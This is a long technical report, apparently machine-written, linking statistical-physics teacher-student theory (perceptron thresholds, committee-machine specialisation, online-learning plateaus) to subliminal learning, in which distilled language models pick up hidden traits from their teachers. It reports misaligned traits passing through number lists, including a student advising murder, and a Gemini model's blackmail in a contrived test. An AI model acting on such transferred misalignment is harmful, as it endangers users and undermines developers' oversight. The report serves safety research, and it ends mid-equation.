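# Sharp thresholds in teacher-student learning and the prediction of unintended transfer

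## Two meanings of teacher and student, and what a sharp threshold is

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They call this distillation. The student can pick up traits of the teacher that the developers never meant to pass on, sometimes from text that shows no visible sign of them. As developers increase the amount of training data or the strength of the trait in the teacher, the trait might appear in the student gradually, or it might stay absent and then appear all at once. Which of these happens is an open question, and it is also unclear whether anyone could predict it before training.

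Physicists developed a theory of teachers and students decades before today's language models. In this theory, a student neural network learns from examples that a teacher network has labelled, and in some versions the student changes abruptly once the amount of data passes a critical value. Research on language models uses "teacher" and "student" differently and defines success differently, though the physics results look relevant to the transfer of unwanted traits.

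### The number-sequence experiment

The best-known case of unwanted transfer comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026). They used a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) to tell a language model to love owls, and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded every reply that strayed from a strict number format, which removed 23 to 38 percent of the data (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026). They then trained each student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the owl prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

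When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12 percent for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control student also trained on number lists from the same model, so neither fine-tuning alone nor training on number lists in general can explain the gap.

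Cloud and colleagues also checked whether their filter had missed something. They used language models to search the data for the trait and read many examples themselves, but neither method found reliable signs of it. Changing the student gave stronger evidence. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher shifted a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). The effect therefore seems to be specific to models whose weights share an origin.

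Some of the traits are harmful. Number lists from a misaligned teacher produced a misaligned student, even when the lists contained no numbers with bad associations, such as 666. One student told a user who was fed up with their husband, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science quoted in its headline.

In the comment thread under *Subliminal Learning*, however, Cloud and colleagues say they could not get "wealth seeking behavior" to transmit, and they doubt that a password of arbitrary length would. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains only a small low-rank correction to them. Transfer rose and then fell as they raised the rank of the correction, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. "More training" can therefore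 refer to several different quantities, and any claim about a threshold has to specify which one is varied.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from June 2026, traces two quirks of Gemini 3 Flash (doubting that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test) largely to the Gemini-written answers in its training data. Removing the prompts most closely tied to each quirk had almost no effect. The teacher and student started from different weights, which the team counts as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense.

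Both are cases of unintended transfer, in which a student acquires a property of its teacher that nobody meant the data to convey. Subliminal learning is the special case in which the data are unrelated in meaning to the trait. It differs from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model broadly harmful, because there the harm is visible in the data.

### Planted and distilled teachers

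In the physics literature, as Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) describe it in *Statistical physics of inference*, the teacher draws some hidden values at random and generates data from them. The student gets the data, plus some information about how they were generated, and has to infer the hidden values as precisely as possible. The original example was the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff. The experimenter fixes the teacher's weights, feeds it random inputs, records the outputs, and asks how close a student can get to those weights from the recorded inputs and outputs alone. Physicists call the hidden values a planted solution, hence the term *planted teacher*, and the student succeeds if it recovers all of them.

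A *distilled teacher* is a trained model whose outputs are used to train another model, the student. The student needs to perform its task, but it doesn't matter whether it reproduces the teacher's weights. The concern is that it will recover one particular part of the teacher that is barely visible in the training outputs.

The starting points differ too. A planted student usually begins with no information about the teacher's weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher was the student's own starting point plus a prompt, so their weights were identical before training. Training could only move the weights apart, even as the behaviour grew more alike. Physicists usually measure success by the agreement between weights, but that is useless here and has to be replaced by some measure of the trait itself.

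Distillation can be soft or hard, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both. The teacher assigns probability π_T(a | s) to token a (a word or piece of a word) coming next after the text s, and the student assigns it probability π_θ(a | s). Soft distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution by minimising a divergence D(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)) at every position. Hard distillation draws one token a* from the teacher and minimises −log π_θ(a* | s). If D is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two losses differ on average only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student, so they have the same ideal solution. With finite data they can still produce different students.

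The number experiments are more surprising because they used hard distillation. In soft distillation, the teacher's probability for "bear" can be part of the training signal even when the text never mentions an animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures how much this contributes to transfer, using a bear preference in the small model Pythia-160M and a loss restricted to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from that loss drastically reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

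A hard-distilled student learns only from samples of the teacher's output. If the trait shifts the teacher's probabilities by a small amount ε, the student needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to distinguish the shift from noise. This is a kind of threshold, but whether it counts as sharp depends on how "sharp" is defined.

### What makes a threshold sharp

A control parameter is something the experimenter sets, such as the amount of data. An order parameter is something the experimenter measures, and a change in it marks the transition. Zdeborová and Krzakala give an example with playing cards. Each of N people receives a card marked +1 or −1. M randomly chosen pairs then answer whether their cards match, and each answer is true with probability ρ. The cards are the planted solution, and the student sees only the answers.

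The control parameter here is the average number of questions that involve any one person, c = 2M/N. The order parameter is the overlap, the fraction of people whose card the student gets right (up to swapping every +1 with −1, which would leave all the answers the same). For very large N, doing better than chance is possible only if

c > 1/(2ρ − 1)²

If the answers are correct 75% of the time, the critical value is 4 questions per person. At 3.9, no method does better than a coin toss, while at 4.1 some do. For networks with real-valued weights, the overlap is usually the cosine of the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors.

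In the card game, the overlap rises continuously from one half once c passes 4, so its graph has a kink there. This is a second-order transition. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. Two stable states compete around the jump, and a learning algorithm can stay stuck in the worse one even when the data already contain enough information. The theory therefore often has two thresholds, one where the data contain enough information and a higher one where an efficient algorithm can use it.

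The usual control parameter for neural networks is the sample ratio α, the number of training examples divided by the input dimension (or by its square for very wide networks, which have correspondingly more weights to determine). For a language model, the right divisor is not obvious. With ten thousand number lists as training examples, α is about one in a million if we divide by the seven billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B, but nearly three if we divide by the 3,584 components of that model's internal vectors.

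Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Physicists define a phase transition as a point where the free energy is not smooth, and for finite N the free energy is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is always smooth. The jump or kink exists only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite system it appears as a steep climb or a tight bend, an effect known as finite-size rounding. Zdeborová and Krzakala use a separate term, "cross-over", for rapid changes in general.

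This is a real problem for anyone reading transfer curves, because nearly all of them will look like an S. The share of answers that name an owl cannot go below zero or above one, so the curve has to flatten at both ends, and it may be quite steep in between. Steepness on its own proves nothing. The test is to change the size of the system. Measure the range of the control parameter over which the trait goes from a tenth of its final level to nine tenths, then repeat with larger N. At a true jump that range shrinks towards zero. For an ordinary S-curve it stays about as wide as it was. (For a kink, the thing to watch is whether the bend at the onset tightens.)

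A badly chosen order parameter can also create the appearance of a threshold. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) counts any rise in the probability of the teacher's trait as subliminal learning, a definition with no threshold built in. Counting how often a student mentions owls is a cruder measure. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and passed the preference down ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the base model trained on its predecessor's number lists. When they removed the model's default system prompt at test time, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but a probe of their internal activations still showed a shift in the owl direction on every prompt. A plot of mentions alone would have been flat at zero, and a reader might have mistaken any later rise for a sudden onset.

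### Lazy training and feature learning

The argument for gradual transfer depends on how far training moves a network. Let f(θ) be the network's output with weights θ, and let θ0 be the weights it starts from. Close to the start,

f(θ) ≈ f(θ0) + J(θ − θ0)

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each output changes per small change in each weight at θ0. Any smooth network behaves like this at the very beginning of training. Training is lazy, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define it, if it keeps to the path of this linear approximation until it stops. For a squared-error loss with target outputs y*, they show that this happens when

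‖f(θ0) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(θ0)‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1

with D²f for the second derivative. Roughly, the target has to be near, and the outputs have to respond strongly to the weights without the response itself bending much. The condition is sufficient, and training can be lazy without it.

In the lazy regime J stays fixed, and what the network learns depends on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, the matrix of inner products between the gradients at different inputs. A small training step on input x changes the output on x′ in proportion to K(x′, x). If x is a list of numbers and x′ is a question about animals, a non-zero K(x′, x) is enough for training on the numbers to shift the output on the question.

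In the opposite regime, feature learning, the internal representation changes substantially and the kernel changes with it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes using a planted teacher with three neurons. They trained a two-layer student from small initial weights and again from large ones, and both runs reached almost zero training error. The student's neurons turned towards the teacher's when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved and did not align with them when the weights were large. In a 100-dimensional version, the error on new data increased with the size of the initial weights. Physicists call the point where student units align with teacher units specialisation, and several of the sharp thresholds in the planted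 literature are thresholds for specialisation.

Lazy learning can still produce abrupt changes. A steady shift in a model's scores can flip its top answer at a definite point, and Lavie and colleagues list generalised linear models among the systems with exactly known thresholds.

### Two expectations

The planted-teacher model suggests a threshold, with the trait as a hidden feature of the teacher that the student doesn't pick up at all below some critical amount of data or some critical strength. The owl experiment instead suggests gradual growth, because the student starts close to its teacher, fine-tuning changes it only slightly, and each example adds a little more of the trait. This fits the theorem of Cloud and colleagues about a single small training step. Both inferences extend the theory beyond the systems for which anyone has proved it.

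The difference has practical consequences. If transfer is gradual, a developer can train on a tenth of the data, measure a small shift and extrapolate. If there is a threshold, the same pilot run may show nothing and the full run may go wrong anyway, although a developer who knew where the threshold was could stay safely below it. Four questions divide the two views:

- How far does fine-tuning move a model from its starting weights? The linear approximation, and most of the case for gradual transfer with it, holds only nearby.
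- What must teacher and student have in common? Planted students start from nothing and the owl student started from its teacher's own weights, with the Gemini models somewhere in between.
- What do measured transfer curves look like, and do any of them sharpen as the models get larger?
- Can anyone forecast the onset before training, from the data and the starting weights alone?

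## The case for thresholds in the amount of data

The smallest network with a sharp threshold is a perceptron whose N weights can each be only +1 or −1. A teacher of this kind labels random inputs, and the student has to work out the teacher's weights from the labels. At the start there are 2^N candidate students. Each example eliminates the candidates that would have given it the other label, and learning is complete when only the teacher is left. The surviving candidates improve for a while, then all the remaining wrong ones disappear at almost the same moment, which a short calculation can estimate.

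### Counting the wrong students

Measure how close a candidate is to the teacher by its overlap R, the average over all N positions of the student's weight times the teacher's weight. The teacher itself has R = 1, and a student that agrees with it on exactly half the weights has R = 0. In general, a student with overlap R has a fraction (1 + R)/2 of its weights right. For large N there are about exp[N·H((1 + R)/2)] such students, where

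H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the entropy of a biased coin. Students that are half right are by far the most common kind, and the number falls as R rises towards 1.

Better students are rarer, but they are also harder to eliminate. Two weight vectors with overlap R stand at an angle of arccos(R) to each other, and they disagree about a random input with probability arccos(R)/π. Each example therefore eliminates that fraction of the students at overlap R. After αN examples the expected number of survivors is about exp[N·s(R)], with

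s(R) = H((1 + R)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

Physicists call s(R) the annealed entropy. Where it is positive, the expected number of wrong students grows exponentially with N, and where it is negative, that number shrinks towards zero. For several overlaps, the table lists both terms, their sum at α = 1.3, and the α at which s(R) reaches zero.

| Overlap R | H((1 + R)/2) | Share eliminated per example | s(R) at α = 1.3 | α at which s(R) = 0 |
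|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50.0% | −0.208 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.673 | 43.6% | −0.071 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.611 | 36.9% | +0.012 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 29.5% | +0.046 | 1.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.423 | 25.3% | +0.043 | 1.448 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 20.5% | +0.027 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.199 | 14.4% | −0.003 | 1.28 |

Students that look nothing like the teacher are eliminated first, at α = 1. There are about 2^N of them and each example halves their number, so about N examples are enough to eliminate them. No method could identify the teacher with fewer than N examples, because the teacher's weights amount to N bits and each label supplies at most one. The last students to be eliminated are those at R ≈ 0.7, which have 85 percent of their weights right and remain until α ≈ 1.448. Past that point, s(R) is negative for all R below 1.

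For a perceptron with 1,000 weights, the formula predicts that about 7 × 10^19 wrong students at R = 0.6 remain after 1,300 examples. After 1,500 examples, the expected number at R = 0.7 is about 2.5 × 10^-7.

The overlap jumps at the threshold, in a first-order transition, because no students that nearly match the teacher survive. A student with a single wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on a fraction of inputs of order 1/√N. Over αN examples, the chance that such a student survives falls like exp(−c√N) for some constant c, and there are only N such students. The row for R = 0.9 shows the same effect, with no students left by α = 1.3, when students at R = 0.6 are still plentiful. A survivor picked at random mislabels about a quarter of new inputs just below the threshold and none just above it, where only the teacher survives.

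*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that typical students fitting the data are isolated from one another at every α, and that the teacher differs from them only in its error on new inputs. Kinzel's review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes the same trade-off between entropy and error for a student trained under heavy noise, and also finds a discontinuous change from poor to perfect generalisation.

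Mathematicians have proved the annealed version of the result. Baum and Lyuu showed in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that 2.0821N examples almost certainly leave no wrong student, and their numerical results suggested a value nearer 1.5N. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin (1992) located the change in the expected number of wrong students at α = 1.44797, with numerical calculations for N up to 1,000,002. Beyond that value, the expected number shrinks only as 2 to the power of −√N (times a constant), as one would expect if students with one wrong weight are the most likely to survive. Phase transitions also appear in the more general learning-curve theory in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, which Haussler, Kearns and colleagues derived without the physicists' unproved steps.

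### Why the exact threshold is lower

The calculation averages the number of survivors over all possible data sets, and this average can be very different from the number for a typical data set. Suppose that one data set in e^(0.01N) leaves e^(0.05N) wrong students and every other data set leaves none. The average is then e^(0.04N), which is exponentially large in N, even though almost every data set leaves no wrong students.

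Something similar happens in the perceptron. An example consistent with one student is usually consistent with similar students too. If most of the inputs lie far from the teacher's dividing line, they rule out few students, and exponentially many remain. Such data sets are exponentially rare, but they leave enough students to keep the average number high after the typical number has dropped to zero.

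The quantity that describes a typical data set is the average of the logarithm, E[ln Z], where Z is the number of survivors. It cannot exceed ln E[Z], the annealed quantity, so 1.448 is an upper bound on the true threshold. Physicists calculate E[ln Z] with the replica method. They compute the average of Z^s, which describes s copies of the student that share a data set, and then let s go to zero.

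Györgyi used the methods of statistical physics to find the transition in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* the same year. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* puts the transition at about 1.245. Below that value, exponentially many students fit a typical data set, and above it only the teacher does. A later computation in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives 1.249 ± 0.001.

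The annealed shortcut thus puts the threshold about 16 percent too high, but it gets the kind of transition right. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, compared the shortcut with the replica theory and found it a very good approximation when the student can represent the teacher exactly.

If coin tosses, rather than a teacher, decide the labels, a perceptron with ±1 weights can typically fit them only up to α ≈ 0.833. Between 0.833 and 1.245, a perfect fit therefore exists only because a teacher produced the labels, but the data do not determine which teacher.

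The threshold also rises with the amount the student has to learn. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) finds the same first-order transition with more than two classes. The thresholds for three classes are roughly twice those for two, because the student has to recover k − 1 independent sets of binary weights from a teacher with k classes.

All of this depends on the weights being discrete. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that when the weights vary continuously and the training error is a smooth function of them, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, with no final jump to zero. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions* likewise finds no transition for a perceptron in which a fifth of the weights are Gaussian and the rest are zero. Language models store their weights at finite precision, but the steps are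 so fine that the continuous case is surely closer. The single perceptron alone would therefore make a weak case for thresholds in language models, but with a second unit, a threshold appears even for continuous weights.

### Two units that the student cannot tell apart

*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) studies a network of K perceptrons that receive the same input and vote. The output is the sign of the total. The student has the same structure as the teacher and has to recover the teacher's weights for all K units, knowing the distribution they were drawn from.

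With two units, the label is +1 when both output +1, −1 when both output −1, and 0 when their outputs differ. The teacher's two weight vectors are W₁ and W₂, with sum S and difference D. Inputs that point along S tend to get the label +1, so the student can estimate S fairly well from even a modest number of examples.

D is harder to learn. Swapping the teacher's two units turns D into −D but changes no labels. The labels therefore depend on D only through the square of the input's component along D. A label is zero when that component is larger, in absolute size, than the component along S. For a student with no estimate of D, moving towards D is no better than moving towards −D, and with few examples the optimal student does neither. It assigns the same vector, an average of the teacher's two, to both of its units.

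Past a critical amount of data, a small guess in either direction explains enough of the zeros to reinforce itself, and each student unit settles on a different teacher unit. This is called specialisation, and Aubin and colleagues place it at α ≈ 2.04 for Gaussian weights. The overlap rises continuously from that point, so the curve has a kink there and the error on new inputs falls quickly afterwards. The card game has a kink for a similar reason, because two mirror-image solutions fit its data equally well too.

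A single perceptron has no specialisation transition because it has no second unit to swap places with. Networks of linear units do not have one either, however many layers they have. The sum of two linear units is just S applied to the input, so D never affects the labels. A specialisation threshold therefore requires both interchangeable parts and a nonlinearity that makes the differences between them affect the labels.

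With binary weights, the data determine the teacher once α reaches about 1.54, at which point the best possible student would jump straight to perfect generalisation. However, that student might have to search through exponentially many candidates. The efficient algorithm that Aubin and colleagues used starts to specialise at about 1.58, improving continuously, and jumps to perfect generalisation only at about 1.99.

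### What the data determine and what an algorithm can find

The algorithm is approximate message passing, or AMP. It keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight, passes them back and forth between the weights and the examples, and repeats until they stop changing. Physicists like it because a small set of equations tracks its progress exactly in very large systems. In trials with 10,000 inputs, averaged over ten runs, Aubin and colleagues found excellent agreement between those equations and the algorithm's results. Many researchers also conjecture that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can do better on problems of this type, and the gaps described below depend on that conjecture.

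| Teacher | Data suffice at α ≈ | AMP succeeds at α ≈ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, ±1 weights (perfect recovery) | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Two units, ±1 weights (perfect recovery) | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| Two units, Gaussian weights (specialisation) | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Many units K, Gaussian weights (specialisation) | 7.65K | at least of order K² |

The perceptron count suggests a possible source of such a gap. Students close to the teacher are ruled out early, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps has no series of better and better candidates to follow. The correct answer may therefore be hard to reach even when it is the only one left. Sompolinsky and colleagues describe a related situation in the binary perceptron. For intermediate amounts of data, the state of perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable state in which a learner can get stuck.

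The gap is much wider in committees with many units. A solution with specialised units first appears at about 7.17 examples per input dimension per unit, but it does not become the best explanation of the data until 7.65. As α approaches that value, the error of even an optimal student levels off at about 0.28. It then jumps down, and eventually falls as 1.25K/α. AMP stays at 0.28. It does not leave that level for any α below the order of K², so with a hundred units the data suffice at about 765 examples per input dimension, while the best known efficient method needs something on the scale of ten thousand. (Gradient descent can also stall for long periods as training time grows, even when the amount of data is fixed.)

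For unintended transfer, the gap means there are two reasons a student may lack a trait its teacher has. The training data may not determine the trait, or they may determine it but the training procedure fails to find it. Adding data solves the first problem immediately, but the second may require much more data. If an experiment shows no transfer, researchers cannot tell which reason applies unless they have another way to extract the trait from the same data.

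### Good predictions without the teacher's units

Committee machines are narrow, meaning they have far fewer units than inputs. Until 2025 the theory could not be applied to networks that are both wide and nonlinear when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. That year a group in Trieste extended it to this case, first for one hidden layer and then for several.

*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) considers a teacher with d inputs and k hidden units, where k is proportional to d. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the units' values. The network has about kd weights, a number proportional to d², so α here is n/d², where n is the number of examples.

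The theory has two phases. At low α, the student is in the universal phase, so called because its error doesn't depend on whether the teacher's inner weights are binary or Gaussian. The student predicts the teacher's outputs better as data accumulate, but it learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and the overlap between its units and the teacher's is zero. Past a critical α_sp, student units begin to align with individual teacher units, and the error falls faster and depends on the type of weights.

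Counting unknowns explains why there are two phases. The teacher's output can be expanded in powers of the input. The linear part contains only d numbers, which about d² examples determine completely. The quadratic part is a d × d matrix, so the same examples determine it partially, and increasingly well as α grows. The cubic part has about d³ numbers, too many to learn one by one, so it acts as noise for the student. But all these parts are built from the same kd weights, so once there are enough data to determine the weights, the student learns the cubic and all higher parts at once.

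For a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise), half as many units as inputs, equal output weights and a little noise, the transition comes at α_sp ≈ 5.54, or about eleven examples per weight. With 150 inputs, that means roughly 125,000 examples. The error falls steadily through the universal phase, so someone watching only the error would get little warning of the transition. With odd activation functions such as tanh, which have no quadratic part, the error stays constant until α_sp and then drops suddenly. If the activation is purely quadratic and the teacher's weights are Gaussian, specialisation never occurs, because infinitely many rotated versions of the weights produce identical outputs.

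One of their simulations is relevant to models that share a starting point. They gave a student with 200 inputs exactly the teacher's weights, then used a sampling algorithm to move it randomly among the networks compatible with the data. The overlap with the teacher's units decayed to zero at α = 0.5 but persisted at α = 5. So below the threshold, the data do not keep a student near its teacher even if it starts there. Ordinary fine-tuning is different because it follows the gradient of the loss and then stops, so a student that started with exactly its teacher's weights would stay there.

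### Strong features first

In the transition at 5.54, all the teacher's units have the same output weight, and the student recovers almost all of them together. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens when some units contribute more to the output than others. They gave the teacher output weights of ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 in equal numbers, so half the units had three times the influence of the other half. As α grew, the student first aligned with the strong units, while its overlap with the weak ones stayed at zero until a later transition. If the output weights vary continuously, there is an infinite sequence of transitions, from the strongest features to the weakest.

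A unit's output weight sets the strength of its signal. If the weight is small, the unit changes the labels only slightly, and the student needs more examples to distinguish its effect from noise. Similarly, in hard distillation, detecting a shift of size ε takes an estimated 1/ε² samples. But there statistical confidence grows gradually, whereas here the student's overlap with a unit is exactly zero until the amount of data reaches that unit's threshold, and then begins to grow.

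The layers of a deep network can also be learned in order. According to Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, a student of a teacher with two hidden layers can recover the layer closer to the input before the deeper one, which needs more data. Deeper teachers are also harder to learn overall. For three or more layers, the paper works out only a special class of activation functions, for which all the layers specialise at the same α.

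Here too, the specialised solution can be very hard to reach even with enough data. In the ReLU network with equal output weights, a sampler that started from random weights stayed in the universal solution well past α_sp, and only one that started at the teacher found the specialised solution. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep learning, ended with an error close to that of the universal solution. Where Adam or the sampler reached the specialised solution from a random start, the training time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For teachers whose output weights vary continuously, which is probably the more realistic case, Adam beat the universal solution when it had enough data, and the group calls its results on hardness inconclusive.

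### From hidden units to unwanted traits

None of these papers discusses traits that pass from one language model to another. What follows is this report's inference, based on an analogy between a teacher's trait and one of its hidden units, with an output weight that reflects how strongly the trait affects the text the teacher writes.

If a trait transfers only once the amount of data crosses a threshold, a weakly expressed trait should need more data to appear than a strong one. A student whose teacher has both traits should then, over some range of data amounts, show the strong trait and none of the weak one. On the gradual view, both traits should grow from the first examples, the weak one more slowly. Varying the amount of data and measuring both traits in the same students would therefore separate the two views fairly cleanly, provided the measurement can tell a small slope from none.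 In language models, however, training on one trait may also shift another.

The second consequence is that a low student loss on the teacher's outputs, the measure developers usually watch, doesn't prove that a hidden trait has transferred. In the universal phase, this loss can be low and still falling while the student has recovered none of the teacher's units. If a student imitates the teacher well but lacks the trait, it could still acquire the trait in a longer run on more data, because it may not have reached the threshold yet.

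I think the weakest part of this argument is the analogy itself.

 

A student in the universal phase lacks the teacher's units but still reproduces much of the teacher's behaviour, including the whole linear part of its output. A trait that amounts to a constant shift in the output, such as making one animal's name slightly more likely everywhere, could belong to that part. It would then transfer without specialisation, so the student would not need to cross a threshold to acquire it. The case for a threshold is stronger for a trait that depends on nonlinear interactions, such as one that appears only when several conditions hold at once.

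The theory also mostly assumes that inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, whereas text is highly structured. Barbier and colleagues have extended their one-layer results to correlated Gaussian inputs and tested them on images of handwritten digits. The theory still matched the student's performance, but that setting is very different from number lists written by a language model.

The student also has the same architecture as the teacher and knows the distributions of the teacher's weights and of the noise. It uses the data as well as possible by averaging over every network compatible with them, which no one does when fine-tuning a language model. Seung and colleagues found that the simple approximations generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve when the student cannot represent the teacher exactly, so the thresholds computed for matched networks may not hold for a student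 from a different model family.

Some of the mathematics is also unsettled. Aubin and colleagues proved their formula under a technical assumption they could not prove. Barbier and colleagues consider some of their formulas exact and are unsure of others. For a quadratic activation with Gaussian weights and relatively few units, their equations seem to predict specialisation where a rigorous result rules it out. They suspect numerical error, because the two solutions differ by at most about one percent in the quantity that decides between them.

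Barbier and colleagues argue that their setting is relevant to language models because developers scale the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of weights. That is true of pretraining, but the number-sequence experiments used far less data. Dividing ten thousand lists by the square of 3,584, the number of components in Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, gives an α of about 0.0008. Counting a hundred tokens in each list as separate examples would raise it to 0.08, still far below the ReLU network's 5.54. The comparison is crude, but a planted student with so little data would be deep in the universal phase, with no trace of the teacher's individual units. Yet students trained on number lists still pick up the owl preference. Either such a preference can transfer without specialisation, or the initial weights that the student shares with its teacher make up for the missing data.

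## The case for thresholds in training time

A student can also change abruptly when data are unlimited. In what physicists call online learning, the student sees a fresh example at every step and gradient descent adjusts its weights a little each time, so the number of examples measures training time. The student's error can stay at one level for most of the run and then fall quickly, because the student gets close to a point where the gradient almost vanishes and takes a long time to leave it.

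### The plateau

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla worked this out for the soft committee machine. Each of its K hidden units applies a smooth S-shaped function g to a weighted sum of the N inputs, and the network's output is the sum of the hidden units' outputs. A teacher network of the same kind, with M hidden units, labels the examples.

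Saad and Solla did not track all K × N weights. They tracked the overlap R_in between student unit i and teacher unit n, and the overlap Q_ik between student units i and k. With Gaussian inputs, these numbers determine the error exactly. Write x_i and y_n for the weighted sums inside student unit i and teacher unit n, and let

δ_i = g′(x_i) · [Σ_n g(y_n) − Σ_j g(x_j)]

This is the gap between the teacher's output and the student's, multiplied by the slope of unit i. Each example moves the unit's weights by ηδ_i/N times the input, where η is the learning rate. For large N the randomness of single examples averages out, which leaves

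dR_in/dα = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

where α is the number of examples per input dimension and the brackets average over inputs. A student unit turns towards a teacher unit when its error signal correlates with that teacher unit's activity. The η² term comes from the finite size of the steps.

In the main example, student and teacher have three units each, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the student's initial overlaps with the teacher are below 10⁻¹². The student's units soon become nearly interchangeable. For small η, the theory puts every overlap with a teacher unit at 1/√(K(2K − 1)), where K is the number of units in each network. This is about 0.26 for K = 3, and each student unit points at the average of the three teacher units. The error stops falling at this stage, at 0.0203. A student that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, so this one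 has removed 96 percent of that error, although none of its units resembles any particular teacher unit.

Identical units receive identical gradients, so gradient descent moves them together and never apart. This makes the symmetric state a fixed point, but an unstable one. Suppose one student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by r, while its overlaps with the others fall by r/(K − 1). To first order the error does not change, so the loss curve shows nothing. The deviation nevertheless grows in proportion to its own size, as exp(ηα/τ), with

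τ = (π/2K) · (2K − 1)^(1/2) · (2K + 1)^(3/2)

For three units, τ is about 21.7, and for many units it approaches 2πK. When the deviation is large enough, each student unit comes to match a different teacher unit, and the error falls exponentially to zero.

These plateaus also occur without fresh data. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* found plateaus in simulations of gradient descent on a fixed training set, and they match the equilibrium theory quantitatively at small learning rates.

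### How long the plateau lasts

The growth law is m(t) = m₀ exp(λt), where m is the asymmetry and m₀ its initial value. If the asymmetry becomes visible at m = 0.1, the escape time is

t = ln(0.1/m₀)/λ

For three units and η = 0.1, λ is 0.1/21.7, or about 0.0046 per unit of α.

| Initial asymmetry m₀ | Escape time (examples per input dimension) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 500 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 |
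| 10⁻¹² | 5,500 |

Each tenfold reduction in m₀ adds 500 examples per input dimension to the wait before escape. An asymmetry ten billion times smaller therefore makes the wait only eleven times as long. In the last row, m is only 3 × 10⁻⁷ halfway through the wait, and it grows from 0.008 to 0.1 in the final tenth.

A random student with N inputs starts with overlaps of about 1/√N, so the wait before they climb grows as log N. The climb itself takes roughly the same time at every N. Because it does not get narrower in α as N grows, this is a delay rather than a true phase transition by the finite-size rounding test. The climb's share of the whole run does shrink, but only as 1/log N.

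### Proof, and students larger than their teachers

Saad and Solla derived their equations by physicists' methods. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that the overlaps in an actual training run stay within about 1/√N of the equations' solution over any fixed range of α. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of hidden units, and a bounded, smooth g, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which is unbounded.

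They then gave the student L more units than the teacher's M. With noise of variance σ² on the labels, and training only in the first layer, the final error for small η is

ε ≈ (σ²η/2π) · (L + M/√3)

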